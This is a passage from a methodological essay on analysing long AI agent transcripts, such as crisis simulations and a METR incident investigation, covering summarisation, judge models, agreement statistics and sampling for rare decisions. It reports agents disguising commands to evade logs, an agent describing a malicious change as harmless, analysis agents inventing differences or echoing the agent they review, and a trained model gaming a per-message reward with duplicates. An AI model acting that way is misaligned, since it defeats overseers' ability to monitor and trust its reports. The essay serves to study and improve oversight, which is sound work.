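An analyst can't write the list by hand for thousands of pages. The table shows what three automated methods might produce for these turns of the Corland run.

| Method | Result for turns 205 to 260 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of summaries | "After weighing military options, Corland proposed talks" | The strike order, its cancellation and the blockade |
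| Labels from a codebook | Military planning (205–257), diplomacy (258–260) | The cancellation and the blockade |
| Search for orders to strike | Turn 212, with a link | The cancellation and the blockade |

To summarise 13 million tokens, a model might read 50,000 at a time and write 500 about each chunk. The 260 summaries come to 130,000 tokens, which is still too long for one chunk, so the model summarises them in three groups and then combines the results. If a detail has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of these three rounds, it has about a 50 percent chance of reaching the final version. Rejected options are especially likely to drop out because little that happens later depends on them. A reversal can disappear even if every chunk's summary is accurate, because the plan and its cancellation may be in different chunks and the later rounds may keep only the outcome.

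Labelling with a codebook applies the same categories to every turn, so different parts of a run can be compared. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a codebook called Act·ONOMY, built from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in 20 research papers. It has 10 broad actions, such as planning and evaluating, which divide into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The paper's software attaches a quotation to every label, which makes the labels easy to check, but it produces a great many of them, such as 53 for one 16-turn run.

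In that run, a coding agent was trying to fix a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites. It wrote that testing its change would be prudent, noted that it couldn't run a Django server, and submitted the change anyway. The attempt failed. A reader would want this decision on the list, but of the four labels that Gao and colleagues highlight for it, one is for reasoning, two are for evaluating and one is for executing. None is from Act·ONOMY's separate category for deciding, so an analyst who looked only there would miss the decision. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful ones. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so the pattern is worth following up but is not an established sign of failure.

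A codebook can also hide an act that its designers did not anticipate. Act·ONOMY's software can propose a new category, but only if the model identifies the act as fitting none of the existing ones.

Interactive search suits an analyst who already suspects something. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* introduces Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce for asking questions about transcripts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. An analyst can ask in ordinary language why one version of a model does worse than another (an example adapted from Transluce's *Docent Agent*). In the workflow in Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a judge model checks each transcript for one behaviour, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and a separate step groups the results by cause. Transluce's *Search and Clustering* explains how to include clickable citations in the results. For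 a single long run, the analyst would have to ask the same question about one stretch of turns at a time.

Search results depend on the question the analyst chooses. Transluce warns that judge models interpret their instructions literally, so a search for orders to strike might skip an order to "neutralise the bridgehead". Searches for rare acts also tend to return mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of Corland's 600 turns contain a threat against an ally, and that the judge finds 80 percent of the real threats and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other turns. The search will return about 4 real threats and 12 false ones. It is still worth doing, because reading 16 passages takes only a few minutes, but reporting all 16 as threats would be badly wrong.

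### Thirteen million tokens on one timeline

The Transect package combines recorded events with labels from a codebook. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and Meridian Labs, which makes the transcript analysis library Inspect Scout. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends transcript analysis because it can show why an agent failed as well as how often. Inspect Scout provides a common format for transcripts, runs scanners over them and stores the results. Transect adds a reusable configuration for each family of tasks and a report that puts all the results on one timeline.

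A *structural scanner* extracts facts already in the log, such as operator messages, compactions and the tokens used in each turn, without calling a language model. A *judged scanner* uses a judge model to classify what the agent was doing. The built-in scanner for phases uses a closed vocabulary, which the analyst should fix before analysing the runs to be compared. This makes it harder to pick categories that suit a conclusion the analyst has already reached. Transect always adds "none of the above", because a judge model that has to choose among unsuitable categories may give the same wrong label every time.

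The analyst can have one model judge each turn once, have it repeat the judgement several times, or use several different models. When the judgements differ, the most common label is used. The report links each label to its source turns, and the stored results include the individual judgements, so another researcher can re-examine them without calling the models again.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent had to research and write a paper on how to detect when new data would make a certain kind of model less accurate, without knowing the correct answers for that data. Its brief was based on an unpublished machine-learning paper. A human operator could help with practical problems but didn't direct the research. The main agent, or *orchestrator*, made 554 tool calls, launched 79 sub-agents and received 57 operator messages. The software compacted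 its context eight times. The run generated about 13 million tokens, 89 percent of them in delegated work.

Claude Opus 4.7 also served as the judge. It labelled each of the orchestrator's 580 outputs five times, reading the full text of the output and up to three outputs on either side. It did this with two vocabularies, one for research in general and one for this task. With each vocabulary, all five labels agreed for about 82 percent of outputs. Merging neighbouring outputs that had the same label in the task vocabulary gave 129 phases.

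The run began with a long setup of permissions and tools. The middle alternated between building tests and running them, and the end was mostly writing and self-review. Writing and self-review used 10.7 million of the run's 14.5 million "new-work" tokens, a measure that also counts text the agents newly read. Developing ideas for a solution used about 22,000.

Only two outputs had the label "hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues point out that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or that the judge may have missed some because it could give each output only one main label. Both outputs came after the agent had proposed its detection method. Its choice of that method was probably one of the most important decisions of the run, so it must appear under another label or inside a sub-agent's work. The small token count for ideas is also a poor measure of their importance, since an agent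 can choose a method in one paragraph and spend a week carrying it out.

The timeline therefore shows someone compiling a list of decisions where to look, but they still have to find the decisions themselves. Delegated work is the hardest part to cover because Transect gives each sub-agent one label, which by default describes what the orchestrator asked it to do. A sub-agent that was asked to survey the literature but spent its time debugging would still be labeled a literature survey. If an aide in the Corland run rejected a report that Vesk's exercise was genuine, the aide's label would probably be "intelligence" and the rejected report wouldn't appear.

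A custom scanner recorded 922 cases in which one agent session read a file that another had written. These records help an analyst follow a decision from one agent to the next, but opening a file doesn't show that the agent used its contents. Neither the fixed rules nor the judge could assign a purpose to 558 of the 922 cases.

Events that are close together on the timeline may be unrelated. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the 57 operator messages, which is fewer than expected by chance. There were 128 changes of phase in 580 outputs, and if they had been scattered at random, a new phase would have begun within three steps of about half the messages. The operator wrote mostly during the long opening stretch, when the phase seldom changed. Pilditch and colleagues describe their counts as co-occurrences, not effects.

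Some default settings could also mislead an analyst. Unless the analyst chooses which attempt at a task to study, Transect uses the earliest successful one. The built-in phase scanner, unlike the custom ones in this case, gives the judge excerpts of at most 300 characters from each turn's message and reasoning. In turns as long as those in Payne's crises, that would leave out most of the options the agent considered.

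### Six days for 1,300 transcripts

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a much larger record, which investigators had to read in a hurry. After an incident involving OpenAI's agents, three investigators spent six days at the company with about 1,300 very long transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed their own sub-agents, to look for patterns and pick out a small number of passages for people to read. This used roughly $400,000 of computing credits.

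The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, so their output was also too long to read properly. The investigators spot-checked as much as they could, but short passages were hard to understand without a lot of context. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people couldn't have done the work in the time available.

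For one question, the investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had the feature they were looking for. The 95 percent interval for the true share is wide, from about 17 to 48 percent. But a random sample allows them to estimate the share with a known margin of error, and passages selected by an analysis agent don't.

METR estimated that the record covered a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity, and some transcripts ended early. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, and a structural scanner would have copied those false entries as facts.

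OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases, but readers can't check these against the originals. A list of decisions should likewise label each passage it cites as a quotation, a paraphrase, or a provider's reasoning summary.

### Motives that come from the summary

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious change a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. METR saw no evidence that either analysis agent had done this intentionally.

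GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and in the Transect case Claude Opus 4.7 judged a run by Claude Opus 4.7. When the judge and the agent are the same model, the judge may find the agent's phrasing natural and repeat it. It would be worth having a different model judge part of the record to see whether its account differs.

A summariser can also supply a reason when the agent gave none. At turn 231, Corland's agent cancelled the strike without explanation. A summary might read, "To avoid escalation, Corland cancelled the strike." Nothing in the transcript supports that motive, though it is a sensible guess and makes the sentence more readable. If an analyst then counts how often the agent acted out of restraint, the count will include this invented motive. The earlier tests of reasoning text can't help, because they would be testing the summariser's words.

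Transect can also create this problem. After labelling the phases, it can have a judge model write a headline and a short summary for each one from a limited selection of excerpts. Pilditch and colleagues caution that agreement on the labels is not evidence that the headlines and summaries are accurate.

In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) summarise coding runs in a stricter format, with one field each for the goal, the material the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. They instruct the summarising model to describe observable actions and edits and not to infer unobserved reasoning. For crisis runs, an analyst could add a field for reasons that accepts only quotations. Software can check that each quotation occurs in the transcript, and a person can then search the rest of the summary for phrases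 such as "in order to" and "because" and ask for the source of each one.

Duan and colleagues also gave the summariser a correct solution to the task so that it could identify the relevant files. Extra information like this could distort the account of a crisis. If the model is told that the run ended in war, it may describe the early turns as steps towards war, so it is safer to have it summarise each part of the run before giving it the ending.

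### When judge models agree

To measure a judge model's accuracy, someone has to compare its labels with those of a person who hasn't seen them. Suppose an analyst and a judge model separately read 200 of Corland's turns and mark the ones where the course changed.

| | Judge: changed | Judge: no change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Analyst: changed | 10 | 10 |
| Analyst: no change | 10 | 170 |

They agree on 180 of the 200 turns, or 90 percent. But most turns contain no change, so they would agree often even if they marked turns at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

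$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each of them marks 10 percent of the turns, so $p_e = 0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An analyst should publish both kappa and the table. The table is at least as informative, because it shows that the judge missed half of the changes the analyst found.

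The agreement score is easy to misread when a second judge model replaces the person. Gao and colleagues compared three models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with each other and with a person, and compared people with each other. The table gives kappa at each level of the codebook. The figures for all three models together use Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.

| Level of detail | Three models together | Each model with a person | People with each other |
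|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 actions | 0.76 | 0.66–0.79 | 0.81 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.71 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.44 |
| 120 finer categories | 0.65 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.27 |

For the ten broad actions, all the figures are fairly high. For the finest categories, the models still agreed with each other quite well, but each matched the person's choice on only 11 to 13 of 36 quotations. Someone who saw only the first column would think the fine labels were nearly as reliable as the broad ones.

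The columns come from different samples, and the first includes only passages that all three models had picked out, which probably raises the models' agreement. It is also hard to say that the models were wrong, because the last column shows that people disagreed about the finest categories just as much. The models may tend to resolve ambiguous cases in the same way. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't treat the finest labels as facts about the run.

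Testing a codebook on tidy examples can hide how much people disagree when they apply it to real transcripts. Two of the researchers had earlier reached a kappa of 0.72 for the sub-actions on 20 descriptions taken from papers. Agreement between people for the sub-actions was only 0.44 on quotations from real transcripts.

Getting the same label repeatedly from one model is even weaker evidence that the label is right. In the Transect case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave 82 percent of outputs the same label every time, but Pilditch and colleagues had no human labels for the run and say that this consistency doesn't make the labels valid. Suppose Corland's agent moves troops into attack positions and calls it an exercise. A judge that accepts this description will write "training" all five times, and judges from other companies may make the same mistake because they are reading the same text.

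Transect can have a *verifier* model review doubtful labels, but the verifier sees the original answer, so its approval isn't independent. A more useful check replaces the category names with neutral codes and keeps the definitions. If many labels change, and more than when the judge repeats its work with the original names, the judge may have been reacting to a word like "hypothesising" instead of applying its definition. Transect also displays a warning when a repeated judge agrees with itself less than 80 percent or more than 95 percent of the time on average.

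### Looking for missing decisions

To find decisions that a list left out, someone has to read some of the turns it skipped, because checking its entries can't reveal them. Suppose the Corland list covers 12 of the 600 turns, and a person reads 60 of the other 588, chosen at random, without finding another decision. The list could still be missing many, since if the skipped turns contained 27 decisions, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time.

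Reading random parts of a run finds common omissions but is likely to miss rare ones. To find rare acts, it helps to list every order that occurs only once in the run, every action that can't be undone, and every action that the instructions forbade. These lists come from the log, so they don't depend on whether the agent or a judge model mentioned the act. Finding rejected options requires a separate search of the text with several wordings, because an agent may write "we considered a blockade" in one turn and "closing the river is out" in another.

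The analyst can also test the whole procedure on a copy of the transcript with known decisions added. If the procedure finds a planted strike order but misses four out of five planted cancellations, the analyst knows to search the real run for cancellations again. Planted passages may stand out more than real ones, so this test probably overestimates how well the procedure finds real decisions.

A person should also read a few long stretches of the run without seeing the list and write down the decisions in them. This is slow, but it can uncover kinds of decision that nobody thought to search for. If the run has many sub-agents, some stretches should come from their work, which made up most of the record in the Transect case.

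## Finding the decisions that represent many runs

If Corland's agent plays the same crisis 100 times, an official will probably want one answer about what it does. An analyst can choose that answer in several ways. Suppose the analyst records the most severe order in each run and finds that the agent went no further than proposing talks in 42 runs, reinforced the border in 33, struck Vesk's brigades in 21, and invaded in 4.

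| Meaning of "representative" | Question it answers | Answer for these runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent decision | What does the agent do most often? | Propose talks |
| Decision closest to all the others | Which single run is most typical of the whole set? | Reinforce the border |
| Set covering the main types | What kinds of thing does it do? | One run of each kind |
| Full distribution | How often does it do each? | 42, 33, 21 and 4 |

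The second answer comes from counting steps on the scale from talks to invasion. The distances from reinforcing the border to each run's decision add up to 42 + 21 + (2 × 4) = 71 steps, while the distances from proposing talks add up to 33 + (2 × 21) + (3 × 4) = 87.

The most frequent decision is the best guess about the next run, and the most central one is a sensible choice for someone with time to read only one transcript. Neither shows that the agent sometimes invades. The covering set includes the invasions, but without frequencies they look as common as offers of talks. An official deciding whether to let the agent issue orders needs the full distribution, preferably with one transcript for each kind of decision.

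The percentages also depend on which runs the analyst keeps. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) started with 345,667 runs from 21 sources and found 213,796 eligible. Two of its filters removed about 43,000 runs for being too short. A very short run may provide little evidence of an agent's habits, but in a crisis simulation a run may end early because the agent started a nuclear war on the second turn. The study logged a reason for every exclusion, and crisis researchers should do the same.

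### Equal scores for different conduct

Counting decisions requires a fixed list to sort them into. If an agent writes its orders as free text, a person or a judge model has to match each order to an action on the list, with the same checks as for a codebook. Rivera and colleagues avoided this step by making their agents choose from 27 actions, but the list didn't capture everything. GPT-4-Base, playing Yellow, once wrote to Red, "Yellow launches a surveillance drone to gain intelligence on Red," which the log records as a message, not a drone flight.

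Rivera and colleagues then sorted the 27 actions into six grades of severity and gave grade $x$ a score of

$$\text{score}_x = 2^x - 4, \qquad x = 1, \dots, 6.$$

| Grade | Score | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| 1. De-escalation | −2 | Peace negotiations, disarmament |
| 2. Status quo | 0 | Waiting, sending a message |
| 3. Posturing | 4 | Military exercise, forming an alliance |
| 4. Non-violent escalation | 12 | Public criticism, cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
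| 5. Violent escalation | 28 | Blockade, full invasion |
| 6. Nuclear escalation | 60 | Tactical nuclear strike, full nuclear attack |

The scores rise steeply because Rivera and colleagues consider the step from conventional to nuclear violence much larger than the step from non-violent to violent action. Subtracting 4 makes peaceful actions lower the total. A nation's *escalation score* for a turn is the sum of its actions' scores, and the researchers average this over the eight nations.

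Adding up the scores loses information about what happened. A non-violent escalation scores 12, a full nuclear attack scores 60, and a neutral act scores 0. If five of the eight nations escalate in one turn by publicly criticising a neighbour and the other three wait, which is neutral, the average score is (5 × 12)/8 = 7.5. The average is also 60/8 = 7.5 if one nation launches a full nuclear attack and the other seven wait.

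The published results contain real examples. The table gives the average score and the average number of severe actions per run in the scenario that began in peacetime.

| Model | Escalation score | Non-violent escalations | Violent escalations | Nuclear actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 64.1 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 33.2 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
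| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.4 |

GPT-4-Base used nuclear weapons 17 times as often as GPT-3.5 and still scored slightly lower. The actions in the table account for only about half of GPT-3.5's score, so the rest must have come from posturing. Claude 2.0 hardly ever used violence but scored slightly higher than Llama-2-Chat, which used it six times a run.

Rivera and colleagues also tried two other sets of weights. Other weights would separate some of these pairs, but in any weighted sum, enough small acts add up to a large one. It is better to publish the number of actions in each grade next to the score, as Rivera and colleagues did, along with the most severe action in each run.

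### The run closest to all the others

A fixed list works less well when agents combine several measures in one decision, because every run may then be unique. Suppose five runs of the Corland crisis end in these decisions:

1. Lodge a protest.
2. Lodge a protest and propose talks.
3. Propose talks and reinforce the border.
4. Lodge a protest, propose talks and reinforce the border.
5. Reinforce the border and strike the brigades.

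No decision is the most frequent, but the analyst can still calculate how much any two decisions differ. One simple way is to add one point for each measure that appears in only one of them, or five points if that measure is the strike.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
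| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 28 |

The *medoid* is the run with the smallest total distance to the rest:

$$\text{medoid} = \arg\min_i \sum_j d(i, j).$$

The medoid here is run 4. It is a real run, so the analyst can open its transcript and test the reasons in it, whereas an average of the five decisions might not match anything the agent did.

Run 4 includes the protest, the talks and the reinforcement, which each occur in three of the five runs, and omits the strike, which occurs in only one. It therefore agrees with the majority on every measure, and would be the medoid however heavily the strike counted. But because it omits the strike, it doesn't help a reader who wants to know about the strike.

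The most frequent decision is a special case of the medoid. If identical decisions are 0 apart and different ones are 1 apart, a decision that $k$ of $n$ runs share has a total distance of $n - k$, which is smallest for the most frequent decision. Developers also use medoids to improve a model's answers. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, they sample several answers and keep the one that is most similar to the others on average. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this as picking the medoid, and *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) describes majority voting as the same method with only exact matches counted as similar.

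Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved that under certain assumptions the method's choice approaches the best possible one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples. Four times as many samples would roughly halve the gap. A few dozen runs may therefore be enough to find a typical decision, although the proof doesn't cover how many runs it takes to find an unusual one.

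### Groups of similar runs

If the runs fall into distinct groups, the analyst can choose several medoids. *K-medoids clustering* picks the $k$ medoids that minimize the sum of each run's distance to its nearest medoid. With two medoids and the distances in the table, the strike in run 5 forms its own group.

That result depends on the strike being worth five points. If every measure is worth one point, run 3 is 2 points from both run 2 and run 5, so replacing talks with a strike counts the same as replacing reinforcement with a protest. One of the best solutions then groups runs 3, 4 and 5 with run 3 as their medoid, and the summary no longer contains a strike. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports this problem in clustering sequences of tool calls. The standard edit distance, which counts every change equally, often grouped sequences that differed in important ways.

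Analysts can also cluster free text by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and a clustering program groups the similar lists. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) did this with 98 answers from an agent that decided who should have access to something. One cluster had 58 answers, another had 37, and three answers were alone in their clusters. The study treated those three as negligible. In a crisis simulation, though, an answer alone in its cluster could be the only one that chooses a nuclear strike, so analysts should read every such answer.

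Large clusters also need checking. A language model labelled each cluster from three examples, and it called the largest, which had 58 answers, "Allow unless both unauthorized and untrusted". If 5 of the 58 had broken that rule, three examples picked at random would have included none of them about 76 percent of the time.

It helps to separate runs by outcome before looking for typical ones. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many tasks in a large coding benchmark an agent would solve, using only 5 or 10 percent of the tasks. Grouping the tasks by whether earlier versions of the agent had solved them, then sampling at random within each group, reduced the median error by 31 to 51 percent compared with purely random selection. Choosing the tasks whose transcripts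 were closest to the centre of each group reduced the average error by only another 3 to 11 percent, though it avoided the worst random draws.

An analyst of crisis runs could likewise separate the runs that ended in war from those that ended in a settlement, then choose a typical run from each group. Separating the runs is easy and probably brings most of the benefit. Ayyad and colleagues were estimating an overall success rate, for which typical runs are ideal, but a method that favors typical runs is a poor way to look for rare conduct.

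### Decisions that ten runs can miss

No method of selection can find a decision that never occurred in the sample. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of invading in each run, the chance that it never does so in ten independent runs is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

An analyst who sees no invasion in ten runs can work backwards to find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. Setting $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$ gives

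$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

This is the 95 percent upper bound. Ten peaceful runs are therefore compatible with an agent that invades in a quarter of its crises.

| Independent runs | Chance of missing an act with a 5% chance per run | Upper bound if the act never occurs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 50 | 8% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 300 | Below 0.001% | 1.0% |

Rivera and colleagues ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in their 30 runs each, so the upper bound on each model's average rate across scenarios is 9.5 percent. This is good evidence that both were less inclined to use them than GPT-4-Base, but weak evidence that they never would.

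Rivera and colleagues recommend pausing a scenario just before a possible escalation and rerunning it from there. This method can also help estimate how often a rare act occurs. Suppose Vesk starts to cross the river in 10 of 100 Corland runs. The analyst reruns the crisis many times from each of these ten points, and the agent invades in 40 percent of the reruns. The analyst then estimates that an invasion follows a crossing in 4 percent of all runs (0.10 × 0.40). The analyst has to include all ten crossings, because using only those that originally led to an invasion would probably make the estimate too high. The estimate leaves out any invasion that doesn't follow a crossing.

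### Why turns are not independent

Turns within a run depend on one another, so counting them overstates how much data a small sample contains. Ten of Rivera and colleagues' runs contain 10 × 14 × 8 = 1,120 turns by individual nations, but each turn's prompt describes what happened earlier, and the agents react to one another. One invasion can lead to a week of retaliation. A run that starts peacefully may also stay peaceful because the agents keep reading about their own restraint.

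Treating such turns as independent can be very misleading. Suppose one in ten of an agent's crises gets out of control, and the agent orders strikes on 10 of the 14 turns in those runs and on none in the others. It then orders strikes on about 7 percent of all turns. If the 140 turns in ten runs were independent, the chance of seeing no strikes would be about 1 in 32,000. The actual chance is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, because there are no strikes whenever all ten runs stay under control.

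A standard formula estimates how many independent observations the turns are worth when someone is calculating an average:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the number of turns in each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between turns in the same run. With ten runs of 14 turns and a correlation of 0.5, the 140 turns are worth only about 19 independent ones.

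Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their error estimates for turn-to-turn changes don't account for correlations between actions, so the true uncertainty may be larger. Analysts can avoid this problem by treating the whole run as the unit when they calculate margins of error. They should also report how many runs contained a nuclear action, because GPT-3.5's average of 1.2 per run could mean that it used nuclear weapons about once in most runs, or twelve times in a single run.

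### Patterns proposed by a model

All these methods need someone to decide what to count or compare. An analyst who doesn't know what to look for can have a language model read some of the runs and propose patterns, such as "the agent offers talks just before it strikes". The analyst then needs to test these patterns on other runs, because a model that reads 60 runs will find some patterns that hold in those 60 only by chance. If it proposes 20 worthless patterns and the analyst tests each at the usual 5 percent level, one will pass on average.

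Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared two ways of proposing patterns. They trained Qwen3-235B in two runs of 3,200 games each to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and fight over Europe. The model's play improved in only one of them. They mainly wanted to know how its behaviour had changed during that run, and sampled 900 games from it.

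In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each game and then each batch of games. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the batch summaries and proposed patterns such as increasing deception.

In the second method, the researchers ran the full transcripts through another model, Gemma 3, and recorded its activations. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, and one responded to references to Napoleon. The researchers looked for features that became more or less common as training went on, and used a language model to describe them and group similar ones. Because the features describe the transcripts rather than the internal workings of the Qwen model that played, analysts could use the method on agents whose weights they don't have.

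To test a pattern, Yan and colleagues showed three judge models two 250-token excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later. The judges answered both with and without a description of the pattern. Thirty-two volunteers did a similar task for 18 of the patterns, and three experts rated 54 patterns for helpfulness without doing the task.

| Source of the patterns | Experts' helpfulness rating | Patterns that significantly helped judge models | Patterns with which volunteers did better |
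|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the patterns from summaries, but those patterns did worst in the tests. A pattern that sounds like an insight into the agent's strategy may not be useful.

Volunteers did best when they were told to look for language that divides the map into "my territory" and "your domain". All their answers were correct, compared with 48 percent when volunteers were given no pattern. When they were told that the model increasingly used foreign languages, only 20 percent of their answers were correct, although a similar pattern had helped the judge models a lot. Several of the volunteers' pairs contained no foreign language, so this pattern could only distract them.

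The comparison is somewhat unfair to the summaries, because deception that develops over several turns is hard to see in 250 tokens, while a royal title is obvious. The results for individual patterns are also noisy, with only about 15 responses each. Yan and colleagues compared every pattern with the same 48 percent, even though some pairs of excerpts were probably easier than others.

They don't report testing the patterns on a separate training run either. The results are evidence that some patterns describe how this model changed, but a model from a second run might not show the same patterns, such as mentioning Napoleon.

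Two other experiments come closer to predicting behaviour. In one, a feature for correctly ending a phase of the game began to differ between the successful and unsuccessful training runs at the sixth step, three steps before their rewards diverged. That could be a useful warning sign, but with only one run of each kind, any lasting difference between them would have looked like a warning sign.

In the other experiment, the researchers put ten patterns, with examples, into the instructions of an untrained Qwen model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2 percent, from 38.20 to 43.65, and they report a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006. Those two statistics would fit 20 games with the patterns and 20 without, but the study describes ten of each. With ten, the published averages and spreads give a t-statistic of about 2.1, and a difference that large would occur by chance slightly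 more than 5 percent of the time. The experiment also can't show which of the ten patterns helped, or whether the examples caused most of the improvement.

The features were more convincing when they led to something the researchers could check directly. The training gave the model a small reward for each message, and one feature showed it sending duplicates. While investigating this, Yan and colleagues found that the model had also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both behaviors. Anyone with the transcripts of a new run could repeat that search without the features.

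## Judging whether the evidence is good enough for policy use

The *credibility* of a simulation, meaning how far someone can rely on it, depends on what it is used for. Suppose an analyst has shown that Corland's agent strikes more often when it has a deadline, and that its written reasons contributed to this. That result is useful to someone who studies AI systems, but it doesn't show that a human president would react to the deadline in the same way, or that a president should follow the agent's advice.

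Governments treat conventional models the same way. The US Department of Defense distinguishes *verification* (whether the program does what its designers specified), *validation* (whether it represents the real world well enough for the intended use) and *accreditation* (an official decision to accept it for a particular purpose). The UK government advises checking models in proportion to the stakes, so a model used for a major decision needs more checks. Under either approach, a ministry that has accepted a crisis simulation for training officers would have to assess it again before using it to predict what an adversary will do.

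### Agents in place of officials

An agent that stands in for an official should make the same choices an official would, and change them in the same circumstances. If a ministry also wants to learn why officials might act that way, the agent's reasons have to resemble theirs.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts. The experts formed 21 teams and advised a US president in an imagined crisis near Taiwan. In the first move, each team recommended when an American carrier group could open fire and whether it could use a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, each team recommended what to do next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulated whole teams of six, in 80 games per set-up.

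The two moves offered 21 possible actions. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action was not statistically significantly different from how often the experts did for 13 of them, and the same was true of GPT-4 for 8. This standard is easy to meet with so few human teams. If half of the simulated teams chose an action, the rate among the human teams would have to differ by more than 20 percentage points to be significant, so the comparison may have missed some real differences. It did find differences in important choices. For example, GPT-3.5 was more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire without human approval.

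Lamparth and colleagues also changed features of the scenario, which applies the same input test to people and models. China's posture affected the choices of the experts and both models. The crew's training affected none of them. The weapon's accuracy affected both models, and the experts' choices leaned in the same direction, but not significantly. These comparisons are better evidence of resemblance than the count of matching actions, because officials usually want to know what would happen if something changed.

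In a cruder test, the researchers described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", and then as an "aggressive sociopath", but neither model's choices differed significantly between the two descriptions in either move. Simulated teams like these can't show a ministry how a change of leadership would affect a crisis. Newer models may do better, and anyone planning to use them can easily repeat the test.

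The models also deliberated differently from the experts. The simulated players made short statements and seldom disagreed, even when instructed to discuss the matter until they reached agreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". A ministry could perhaps use such teams to estimate how often officials would pick a familiar option, but not to find out which argument might divide a cabinet.

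### An AI opponent for NATO officers

When evaluators have no human team to compare a model with, they have to rely on expert opinion. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Afterwards, the attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged how realistically the AI had behaved.

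The specialists recognised the AI's mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and staged media footage. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic oil. But they found it too methodical. It made no nuclear threats and never overreacted, whereas they expected more volatility and risk-taking from the Kremlin.

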